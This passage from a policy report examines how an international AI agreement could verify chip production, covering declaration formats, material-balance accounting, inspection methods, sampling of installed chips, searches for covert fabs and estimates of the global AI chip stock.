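Tonnage thresholds would transfer badly to chip production. At two dies per chip, sixty dies per wafer and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, a fab would need about 240 wafers to supply one of the 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. A fab that processes 4,400 wafers a month would get through that many in less than two days. A threshold low enough to be useful would exempt little more than research lines, so there may be no point in having one for plants that make AI chips.

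A definition of an AI chip would go out of date much faster than a definition of a chemical weapon. Sarin has the same formula as it did in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and the convention's members did not agree to change its schedules of chemicals until 2019. If a chip treaty needed a similar political decision to adopt each new performance measure, it would soon cover the wrong chips. Its members would do better to agree on a general definition of an AI chip and let a technical committee revise the numerical thresholds.

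Annual reporting would also be too slow. Governments have 90 days after the end of the year to declare past production, so they might not report a January batch until March of the following year. They must also declare planned production of scheduled chemicals in advance, but this does not show what a plant actually made.

### Nuclear plants and their design information

Nuclear safeguards begin earlier, with the design of the plant. Under the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government must describe each facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material will move through it, and how the operator will account for that material. Inspectors compare this description with the building. Baker notes that under some agreements, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to a nuclear site. A packaging line beside a registered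 fab could fall under a similar rule even if it made no AI chips.

The timing of the reporting duty has caused trouble in nuclear safeguards. Governments originally had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a facility. When an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Iran could argue that its duty to report had not yet begun. The IAEA had already introduced a stricter rule in 1992, under which states report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran accepted this rule in 2003. In 2007 it said it was suspending the rule, but the IAEA did not accept the suspension. Another secret Iranian enrichment plant, at Fordow, became public in 2009.

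A chip registry should copy the stricter rule, but the rest of the nuclear model fits chip production less well. Nuclear inspectors can follow a controlled material from the moment it arrives, whereas a fab starts with blank silicon that could become almost any chip, so its layout reveals less about its purpose than an enrichment plant's does. Chip makers also replace and rearrange equipment often, so a description of the fab would need frequent updates. The description would also contain some of their most valuable trade secrets.

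### When the duty begins

A registry could require plants to register based on their output, capacity or construction. Output is the simplest trigger, but a new plant would stay off the list until it was already making chips. Using capacity would include plants that could switch to AI chips, but it would add many more entries. Construction gives the earliest warning, although a half-built fab has no production to declare and its owner may change plans.

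These triggers can work together, with each one adding to what the plant must report. In an illustrative scheme:

1. An owner registers a new plant once it decides to build, giving the site, the planned process and the main machines on order.
2. A plant declares its capacity and installed machines before it starts work, even if it will make other products first.
3. It reports production in full from the first wafer, memory stack or package intended for an AI chip.

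Existing plants would enter at whichever stage they had reached. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must make its first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. That deadline seems feasible for addresses and capacities but tight for production records. For the second stage, members would have to decide which processes could make AI chips. They could adopt the threshold in American rules, which treat certain logic chips made on processes of 16/14 nanometres or below as AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

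Full production reports could be monthly. An American rule that took effect in November 2026 already requires monthly reports on some sales of advanced chips. It applies to shipments for American-owned firms in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties, their ultimate parent companies, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports cover sales rather than production, but they suggest that firms could compile the shipment part of a declaration every month.

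### A specimen declaration

The example below follows one month's production of a fictional AI chip, the X1, which has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. All names and numbers are invented. The last column shows which fields come from existing rules or proposals and which are illustrative.

| Field | Logic fab | Memory plant | Packaging plant | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and parent company | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Chemical Weapons Convention; parent from US rule in National Law Review |
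| Location | Address and building | Address and building | Address and building | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Process | 4-nanometre logic | HBM, 12 memory dies per stack | Dies and memory on a shared wiring layer | Illustrative |
| Critical machines installed | 10 EUV machines, 25 DUV scanners | 60 machines for bonding stacks | 40 machines for placing dies | Adapted from Al Ramiah and colleagues |
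| Monthly capacity | 20,000 wafers | 12,000 wafers | 50,000 chips | Adapted from Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Planned changes | Two more EUV machines | None | New line | IAEA safeguards |
| Wafers started | 18,000, including 2,100 for X1 | 11,000 | Does not apply | Adapted from Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Wafers finished for X1 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Does not apply | Illustrative |
| Parts received | Does not apply | Does not apply | 80,000 dies, 330,000 stacks | Illustrative |
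| Yield | 70% of 120,000 dies | 84% of 5 million dies, then 97% of 350,000 stacks | 95% of 40,000 chips | Illustrative |
| Output by product | 84,000 X1 dies | 340,000 stacks | 38,000 X1 chips | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Customer | Designer D | Designer D | Designer D | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Shipments | 80,000 dies to Firm C | 330,000 stacks to Firm C | 37,000 chips to a server maker | Al Ramiah and colleagues; US rule in National Law Review |
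| Added to stock | 4,000 dies | 10,000 stacks | 1,000 chips, 10,000 stacks | Illustrative |

The first six fields change slowly, so the plant could update them whenever one changes. The rest belong in the monthly report. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chip makers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, as part of a separate scheme for limiting production. The monthly wafer count in the specimen is a much less detailed version of that record.

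Started and finished wafers need separate fields because processing takes about three months. A fab that has just doubled its production of X1 dies would immediately report more wafers started, but its count of finished wafers would not rise until the next quarter. The customer and the destination also need separate fields. Designer D buys the dies and the memory, but both go straight to Firm C, so a form that listed only the customer would not show where the parts went.

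Firms would be most reluctant to declare yield, but the declaration would be much weaker without it. From the yields in this example, the verifier can expect 36,000 rejected dies at the fab and 2,000 rejected chips at the packaging plant. If the fab declared only its output, it could report 74,000 good dies instead of 84,000 and send the other 10,000 elsewhere, enough for 5,000 chips. If it also had to declare yield, hiding those dies would mean claiming a yield of about 62 per cent and accounting for 10,000 more rejects, which inspectors could ask to see.

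The three plants may not know how fast the finished chip is, so Designer D would file the chip's specifications separately. Exporters that want the more lenient review of their sales to China must already give the Bureau of Industry and Security suitable figures: TPP, total memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of connections to other chips, the amount of memory in the package and peak power use. They must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. The same requirement in a registry would stop a designer from registering a slow chip and later improving it under the same name. Designer D would also declare the number of dies and memory stacks in each X1 and the quantities it had ordered from each plant.

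## Checking declarations by counting and inspection

A verifier could find some false declarations remotely by checking a plant's figures against one another and against those of its suppliers and customers. Inspectors would then have to check whether the figures also match what is in the plant.

### The material balance

The basic method is the material balance, which nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. For any part and any period:

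*unaccounted for = opening stock + parts received or made − parts used or shipped − parts scrapped − closing stock*

If the records are perfect and nothing has been diverted, the result is zero. In the sample declaration above, the packaging plant received 330,000 memory stacks in a month and used 320,000 of them to build 40,000 chips with eight stacks each. It should have added the other 10,000 to its storeroom. If inspectors find only 9,000 there, 1,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 125 chips.

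The declaration alone would not reveal this gap, since a careful liar would submit figures that balance. Inspectors have to count the stock themselves. Baker argues that even false reports are useful, because a cheating state has to tell a more detailed lie. A single visit might be enough to disprove a plant-by-plant report, whereas inspectors would need to see most of the state's plants to disprove one national total.

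A fab needs one balance for wafers and another for dies. The wafers are fairly easy to count. Fabs move them in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box, so 10,000 wafers fill 400 boxes. Software tracks each box from machine to machine. Every wafer that entered the line must be finished, broken or still in process. The last group is large because processing takes three months.

The die balance is harder because a fab makes its dies instead of receiving them, so the verifier has to work out how many it should have made.

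### From wafers to dies

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

*N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)*

Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's round edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die of 814 square millimetres, the size given earlier for Nvidia's H200, the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

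Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 of these wafers in a given period, which makes 630,000 dies. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the dies work, but the fab declares a yield of 65 per cent. An outsider would find either figure believable.

| | True figure | Declared figure |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies | 441,000 | 409,500 |
| Rejected dies | 189,000 | 220,500 |
| Total | 630,000 | 630,000 |

The fab can now remove 31,500 working dies, and its declaration still balances.

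The formula is too rough to expose this. It ignores the strips between dies, where the saw cuts, and assumes that the whole wafer is usable. If the outer three millimetres are unusable, the effective diameter is 294 millimetres and only about 60 dies fit. Over 10,000 wafers, the difference is 30,000 dies, almost as many as the fab removed. The verifier should therefore take the exact number of dies per wafer from the foundry's layout and confirm it by counting the dies on a few finished wafers. The formula is still good enough to catch a fab that claims to fit only 50 dies per wafer.

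Inspectors could check the yield by running their own tests on dies. They would need to test about 950 dies chosen at random to tell a yield of 65 per cent from one of 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. In practice they would need more, because defects tend to cluster on the same wafers.

Looking at the rejects would be quicker. The fab has declared 220,500 rejects, but 31,500 of these, or one in seven, are working dies that are no longer at the fab. If the fab had to keep its rejects and label each with its wafer and position, an inspector who asked to see 20 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing die. The fab could fill the gaps with scrap from another product, so the inspector would have to examine the dies as well as count them.

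This check requires fabs to keep rejected dies until inspectors have seen them. Baker suggests similar rules for AI chips at the end of their lives, since an owner could sell chips it claimed to have melted. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the rules could require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete. For rejected dies, supervised destruction every month or so would probably be more practical than years of storage.

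### Checking the memory

The 31,500 diverted dies must still be packaged with memory to become AI chips. If each chip uses one die and five memory stacks, as Nvidia's H100 does, finishing them would take 157,500 stacks, on top of the 2,047,500 needed for the fab's declared output. The memory makers would therefore have delivered nearly 8 per cent more stacks than the declared chips could use, leaving aside ordinary losses in packaging.

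To hide the difference, a memory maker could declare fewer stacks than it made, or the packaging plant could claim to have spoiled the extra ones, another 7 per cent of all the stacks it received. The fab's false yield is therefore useful only if a different company, possibly in a different country, also makes a false declaration.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Memory makers may deliver months before the dies arrive, so an honest packaging plant can have a large surplus of memory for a while. A cheater could also use memory stacks bought before the registry began, or store the dies until it found a supply of memory. The verifier should compare dies and memory over several quarters, and treat a surplus that never shrinks more seriously than one that appears before a product launch.

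### Errors and the nuclear precedent

The accounts of nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids rarely balance exactly, because scales have errors and material sticks inside pipes. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for" and judges it against the expected measurement error. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, but a large plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms without a clear sign in its accounts.

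According to Baker, the IAEA therefore combines accounting with other methods. A nuclear plant usually keeps separate accounts for several areas, which narrows down where a loss occurred. Inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large removals, then precise measurements of a random sample to find small ones. They typically check an inventory every one, three or twelve months, depending on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

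If the figures do not match, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. It can repeat the measurements, sometimes with a production line shut down, and request wider access. If it cannot verify compliance, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion. Baker finds that in practice the IAEA seems to reserve this step for cases with relatively clear evidence of a serious violation.

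Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a weapon's worth of material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. This record is encouraging, but states that wanted weapons often built secret plants instead, so the accounting system has had few serious tests.

Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. Accounting errors would come from typing mistakes, late reports and good dies put in the wrong bin. If these errors are random, they partly cancel out over time, while losses from diversion accumulate.

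Suppose honest errors in a plant's monthly balance have a standard deviation of 300 chips, and somebody removes 500 chips a month. After one month, the loss is less than two standard deviations and could easily be mistaken for honest error. After a year, 6,000 chips are missing, but the standard deviation of the total error has grown only to √12 × 300, or about 1,040. The loss is now almost six standard deviations, which is very hard to explain by chance.

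This works only if each month's error is independent of the last. If the verifier used 63 dies per wafer when the true number was 60, the same error would recur every month and look just like theft. The verifier would have to find and correct such errors early, perhaps during a trial period with no penalties for discrepancies.

### How many missing chips would matter

The IAEA can set its thresholds because a nuclear weapon needs a roughly known amount of material, though some critics say the true amounts are two to eight times smaller. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whether monitoring should begin at data centres with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and concludes that current information is not enough to decide.

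One reason is that AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If that continued, the 31,500 missing chips in the example could do in two years what would take about 280,000 today, and a fixed threshold would soon be too high.

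Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that splits a 100,000-chip training run among 20 data centres. Even if this cost 30 per cent more, they think a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will lose very little efficiency, and conclude that the rules would have to cover small data centres too.

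There is also an argument for a higher threshold. Better training methods help all developers, so those with the most chips may still build the most capable models. If an agreement were concerned only with those models, the verifier could concentrate on organisations with very large numbers of chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers mostly at RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define large-scale AI as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. But they add that a limit of hundreds of thousands may be practical, since leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

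These figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, and the example falls between them. The fab has diverted enough chips for three violations if the threshold is 10,000, but it would have to divert that many four times to reach a threshold of 100,000. A registry needs a provisional threshold to operate, and its members should agree in advance on a date to review it.

The time available for detection is easier to estimate. Turning plutonium into a weapon may take months, but a finished AI chip can be used once someone installs it in a server. This is a good reason to check packaging plants, where finished chips first appear, at least monthly.

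### Inspecting a fab

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors use visits, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check whether a fab has its declared capacity and whether it is making or distributing chips without permission. They give these inspections the same feasibility rating and lead time as the registry.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum chip output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. The specimen fab declared ten EUV machines and a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. If each machine prints 100 wafers an hour and runs for 500 hours a month, and every wafer needs 20 passes, then each machine can process 2,500 wafers a month and the fab's limit is 25,000.

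The declared capacity is below the limit, as it should be, but the gap of 5,000 wafers a month is about seven times the number needed to make 31,500 working dies at a 70 per cent yield. Counting machines would therefore expose a large misstatement of capacity but not a moderate diversion. Baker proposes installing instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, to measure actual production. A counter on each lithography machine would give the verifier a figure independent of the fab's records, if seals or other checks showed that nobody had tampered with the counter.

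Wasil and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a model for the visit. Its inspectors tour the plant, then draw up a detailed plan, inspect the site and review its records. In a fab, inspectors might compare wafer starts with data from the software that controls the line, count the boxes in one area and ask to see a few rejects. Wasil and colleagues also suggest sampling chips partway through production to confirm that they have any features an agreement requires.

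The same paper lists hidden manufacturing capacity as the main way to evade these inspections. Baker proposes that inspectors look for undeclared machines and compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. The IAEA does this during and after construction. An undeclared EUV machine would be hard to hide from a thorough inspection because of its size.

**Cameras and seals.** IAEA inspectors put material in tamper-indicating containers or under their own cameras. If nobody has opened a container, they do not have to recount its contents. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement inspections. In a chip plant, the best places for cameras would be the stores for finished dies and memory, the scrap area and the loading dock. Cameras there would also reveal less about the manufacturing process than cameras on the production line.

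**Portal monitoring** puts inspectors at a facility's exits. Under arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, about 30 monitors lived and worked beside a missile assembly plant. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, where the monitors could measure or X-ray it. Baker suggests using the same method to detect undeclared chips leaving a fab.

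Portal monitoring is harder for chips than for missiles because chips are much smaller. The 31,500 missing dies amount to the silicon of 500 wafers, which would make a pile less than 40 centimetres high. Monitors would have to search every bag and toolbox in a plant with thousands of workers. Even for missiles, American and Russian negotiators left portal monitoring out of New START, their 2010 treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Portal monitoring seems better suited to Baker's other purpose, detecting undeclared machines on their way in.

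**Interviews** might reveal a false declaration because several employees would have to know about it. A person with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker, Kulp and colleagues that many employees would normally hear of a change to a chip's photomask, since the company's software requires approval from several levels of staff. Faking a yield figure might take fewer people, but one person would have to alter the test results and another would have to move the dies. Inspectors could question these workers separately and compare their answers.

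Baker and colleagues also recommend that employees meet regularly in person with the verifier, so that a whistleblower does not have to make contact secretly. They say it is unclear how well interviews would work, because that depends on how well the accomplices lie, and a government could restrict the work to a small, closely watched group. AI may also reduce the number of employees who would have to know about it.

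**Record audits** are useful because companies keep records for their own purposes. Engineers need the true yield to find faults in the process, so a fab that declared a false yield would have to keep two sets of figures or mislead its engineers. Auditors can also check whether payments match deliveries. Baker and colleagues rate financial audits as only a supplement because firms can forge documents, though forgery is riskier where employees may report it.

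Records that a suspect does not control can be particularly revealing. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Similarly, if a packaging plant claimed to have returned memory stacks to the manufacturer, inspectors could check the claim against the carrier's papers.

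### Following parts between plants

Material balances account for material within a plant, and chain-of-custody records track it between plants. The sender and the recipient should each record every shipment. If a fab records 80,000 dies sent and the packaging plant records 79,200 received, the verifier knows which shipment to investigate. If both firms record 79,200, the verifier has to rely on the fab's material balance to detect the missing 800.

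A dishonest recipient might wait to see whether inspectors were coming before deciding what to record. The IAEA deals with this by making some plants declare certain material on arrival and hold it for a fixed time, during which inspectors may visit at random and at short notice. Baker suggests a similar minimum holding period for AI chips, so that a storage site cannot always claim that the chips inspectors want to see have just left. Even a few days' delay could be expensive for packaging plants that work around the clock.

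Baker would use video cameras, satellite positioning and secure vehicles during transport. Baker and colleagues propose checking chain-of-custody records through inspections, supported by cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Scher and Thiergart say ordinary serial numbers are not good enough because a capable cheater can fake them. They suggest giving each chip a secret digital key, or using tiny physical differences between chips that no manufacturer can reproduce. Many AI chips already have some form of these identifiers, but nobody knows how well they would withstand an attack by a government.

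An identifier would be more useful if it also linked the finished chip to its origins. For example, the packaging plant could record which wafer each die came from and its position on that wafer. If inspectors later found a working chip whose die the fab had listed as a reject, they would have direct evidence that the fab had declared a false yield.

### Sampling installed chips

Inspectors can also check production figures by examining chips in data centres, where most AI chips end up. Curtis and Wyckoff describe a scheme, proposed by Shavit, in which the verifier would pick installed chips at random and check that each came from a reported sale. An unregistered chip would be evidence that someone had diverted it or that a plant had produced more than it declared.

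Baker describes the check in the other direction, in which inspectors choose identifiers from the register and the data centre has to produce those chips. This finds registered chips that have disappeared. It cannot find unregistered chips, because inspectors choose only from the register, so the verifier needs both checks.

Suppose that a share *f* of the installed chips is unregistered. The chance that one random pick is properly registered is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* picks all are is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one unregistered chip is therefore:

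*P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

To find the sample size for a chosen probability, the verifier solves for *n* and rounds up:

*n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)*

For a 1 per cent share and a 95 per cent chance of detection, this gives 299 chips.

| Share of chips unregistered | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

When the total number of chips is large, the required sample size depends on the share that is unregistered and hardly at all on the total. A fixed number of illicit chips therefore becomes harder to find as the world's stock grows. In a population of 5 million, inspectors would need to check about 1,150 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of 10,000 unregistered ones. In a similar calculation for an extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips in use, Baker found that inspectors would have to examine about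 580,000 a year. He roughly estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year.

The figure of 299 rests on several assumptions:

- Every installed chip has the same chance of selection, including those the operator would like to hide. Inspectors must therefore choose positions in the server racks, not entries from the operator's list.
- The picks are independent and the population is large. In a data centre with only 1,000 chips, ten of them unregistered, about 258 checks would be enough.
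- The check always recognises an unregistered chip. If it missed half of them, the sample would have to double to 598.
- Nobody moves or swaps chips after learning of the inspection.

The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Inspectors cannot sample chips from the whole world at once, so they would choose some data centres and then sample within them. If all the unregistered chips were in one data centre out of a hundred and the inspectors visited ten, they would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Checking 299 chips at every site would solve this but would require 29,900 checks.

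Cheaters could also give two chips the same identifier and install them at different sites. Each chip would pass inspection on its own, so the verifier would have to compare results from all sites. It would preferably inspect several sites on the same day, so that the operator couldn't claim that a single chip had moved between them.

If inspectors check 299 chips and find none unregistered, the verifier can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of all the chips are unregistered, but with 5 million chips that could still mean almost 50,000. Some chips will also appear unregistered because of clerical errors. If one honest record in 200 contains a mistake, a sample of 299 will include one or two mistakes on average, and inspectors will have to trace each back to the factory before accusing anyone.

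Electricity use offers a rough second check. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's power consumption with what its declared chips should draw. This could reveal a large hidden group of chips in a declared building, but it works poorly where old and new chips, or AI and ordinary computers, share a power supply. Neither check covers buildings that inspectors do not know about.

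## Finding facilities and stocks that were never declared

Inspections and material balances check what registered plants declare, but they reveal little about plants that never registered or about chips and machines made before the registry existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many ways of verifying an AI agreement work only if secret chip production is infeasible. A verifier therefore needs separate evidence that its list of facilities and stocks is complete.

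Most published work on this problem is about hidden data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for the construction of new fabs, but does not explain how to tell them from other factories.

### Clues to an undeclared plant

Equipment suppliers' records are probably the best place to start, because an advanced fab needs lithography machines that very few companies make. The verifier could use the same kind of subtraction as for chips:

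*missing machines = machines sold − machines in registered plants − machines known to be in other plants, in storage or scrapped*

Servicing provides a second set of records, because lithography machines need spare parts and regular visits from specialist engineers. If an owner stops ordering parts, the machine is probably idle or someone else is maintaining it. But chip makers also stockpile parts, strip old machines for spares and trade used machines, so a missing DUV scanner may be making chips for cars.

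Customs data can show where equipment went after the sale. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of equipment or raw materials that declared facilities cannot explain. They cite Blue Lantern as a precedent, an American programme that checks arms exports before the government issues a licence and again after delivery. A surge in imports might also mean a company is stocking up before new export controls. Customs data would not cover equipment made in the country that uses it.

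Satellite images could reveal a fab during construction, which takes years. The IAEA already uses such images to check what states report and to plan inspections. From above, however, a fab for AI chips looks much like a fab for other chips, and perhaps like a display factory. A program described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. A similar test on fabs would be useful.

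Large advanced fabs can draw 100 megawatts or more, day and night. Aluminium smelters, chemical works and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Electricity data may therefore be more useful for monitoring a known fab than for finding an undeclared one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using it, along with satellite images, to confirm that a closed fab stays closed.

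A secret fab would also need experienced staff. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that running a fab takes many engineers and technicians whose knowledge comes only from years of work. If several lithography specialists left their employers and stopped appearing in the industry, a verifier might want to know why. But most would turn out to have retired or changed careers, and governments may object to a foreign body tracking their citizens.

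Banks could report unusual payments for equipment. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which a bank's suspicious activity report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Payments to chip makers are harder to interpret because governments openly subsidise the industry. China's main semiconductor fund has provided tens of billions of dollars, according to IAPS, and a secret plant's budget could be a small part of a public programme.

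Whistleblowers can explain what a building is for, which is hard to learn from a satellite image or an electricity bill. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers may be enough to expose a covert chip supply chain. But a government could stop employees from contacting the verifier, and some tips will be mistaken or malicious. Workers may also not know that their plant is unregistered. Publishing the addresses of registered plants would let them check.

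All of these clues will produce false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 20,000 large factories and one is a secret fab. Satellite screening has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the fab, but it also flags 1 per cent of the ordinary factories, or about 200. A second, unrelated clue, such as unexplained orders for spare parts, also has a 90 per cent chance of pointing to the fab and fits 5 per cent of the ordinary factories. Only about ten ordinary factories would match both clues, few enough for inspectors to visit, but the chance that the fab matches both is 81 per cent. Requiring two clues before inspecting therefore reduces needless inspections but makes the verifier more likely to miss a secret fab.

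### Could anyone build a secret production chain?

The main reason to doubt that anyone could build a secret supply chain is that they would have to succeed at every step. Well-funded rivals with no need for secrecy have struggled to match TSMC. GlobalFoundries, then one of the largest foundries, gave up developing seven-nanometre chips in 2018, largely because of the cost. A secret producer would also need memory and packaging, and would have to keep everyone involved from talking.

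MIRI's notes for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* call the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years.

This argument is convincing for production on TSMC's scale, but a cheater could need far less capacity. On the illustrative figures used earlier for a fab's capacity, one EUV machine can process 2,500 wafers a month. At sixty dies per wafer and a yield of only 10 per cent, a plant with one such machine would make 15,000 working dies a month, enough for 7,500 two-die chips. It could fill a 5,000-chip data centre about every three weeks. The plant would still need many other kinds of machine, as well as 60,000 memory stacks a month if each chip used eight, but it could be much smaller than a commercial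 fab and harder to spot.

Older equipment makes the first step easier, because factories around the world already have DUV machines like the ones SMIC used for its seven-nanometre chips. AI chips made with these machines would be slower and use more power, but that handicap may not last. If training efficiency keeps improving about threefold each year, a year from now a chip a third as fast as today's best could do the work that today's best chip does now.

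Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs become more feasible as violations require less computing power. But they argue that such a fab would still be easier to find than the data centre housing its chips. If they are right, the search for hidden data centres would fail before the controls on fabs did.

A state-backed project doesn't need to make a profit, and China's work on EUV lithography shows how far such a project can get. A Reuters investigation, summarised by Semafor, found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers worked on it under fake names, using parts from older ASML machines. The project aims to produce working chips by 2028.

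Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The scientists built a prototype of the industry's most difficult machine, but they needed former ASML staff and old parts, and journalists found out before it had made a working chip. Building a prototype is also much easier than running a fab day and night. Still, the public hears only about the secret projects that are discovered, so one discovery is weak evidence that others would be.

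Dual-use plants are a more serious problem than hidden buildings. A known fab could declare only phone processors but also make some AI chips on the same line. Satellite images would show only a legitimate factory, and phone production would explain its electricity use, machine purchases and staff. An inspector could tell the finished AI chips from phone chips, but only by seeing them. Inspectors would therefore need access to plants that could switch to AI chips as well as to those that declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any fab that the verifier cannot track.

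**Advanced AI** could weaken the argument further. Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent systems might invent ways of making advanced chips that bypass the existing supply chain, and they doubt that anyone can usefully design a verification system for that situation now. More modest advances could also help a secret fab. If AI systems could diagnose faults and tune machines, the fab would need fewer experienced engineers, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. But it would still need machines and materials, and each test of a process change would still take about three months, the time needed to produce a batch of wafers. Better simulation could reduce the number of test batches but probably not eliminate them.

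A complete secret chain therefore seems unlikely in the next few years. Misuse of a known plant seems more plausible, so a verifier with a limited budget should probably spend more on tracking machines and inspecting convertible plants than on searching for hidden fabs.

### The chips that already exist

A government could also cheat by not declaring some of the chips it already has. The best public estimates of the existing stock come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's computing speed counts as two.

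Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the total at 20.2 million chips. This figure appears to count H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. If so, inspectors would have to count a different number of physical chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company accounts, prices, analysts' figures and media reports. Most of its 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times that estimate. The same uncertainty in the total would give a range of about 13 million to 30 million, although errors for different manufacturers should partly cancel out. The data cover only the largest chip designers and don't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips typically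 last three to six years.

The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, which implies that manufacturers added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, manufacturers would add nearly 34 million in 2026, bringing the total above 50 million by the end of the year. A government that delayed the count by a year would have more than twice as much computing power to find.

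### Who has them

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing the owner does not reveal the location, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total.

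Figures for China are particularly uncertain. The Federal Reserve's (2026) data on Chinese AI clusters include only verified systems, and it advises treating them as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Using customs records and domestic production, it later estimated that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China. The two figures measure different things at different dates, but the gap between them shows how much estimates depend on the method.

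Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One takes the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be from 10 to 80 per cent.

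One of the alleged cases involved the kind of check that a verifier would make. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

### Making a baseline count

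Public estimates are far too rough to use as a baseline, since an error of several million chips could easily hide a million missing ones. The verifier would need the manufacturers' own records. Scher and colleagues propose that owners declare their chips to national authorities, which would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. International inspectors could check samples of those records and visit suspicious sites. Governments could also buy broken chips and destroy them, so nobody could repair them for use elsewhere.

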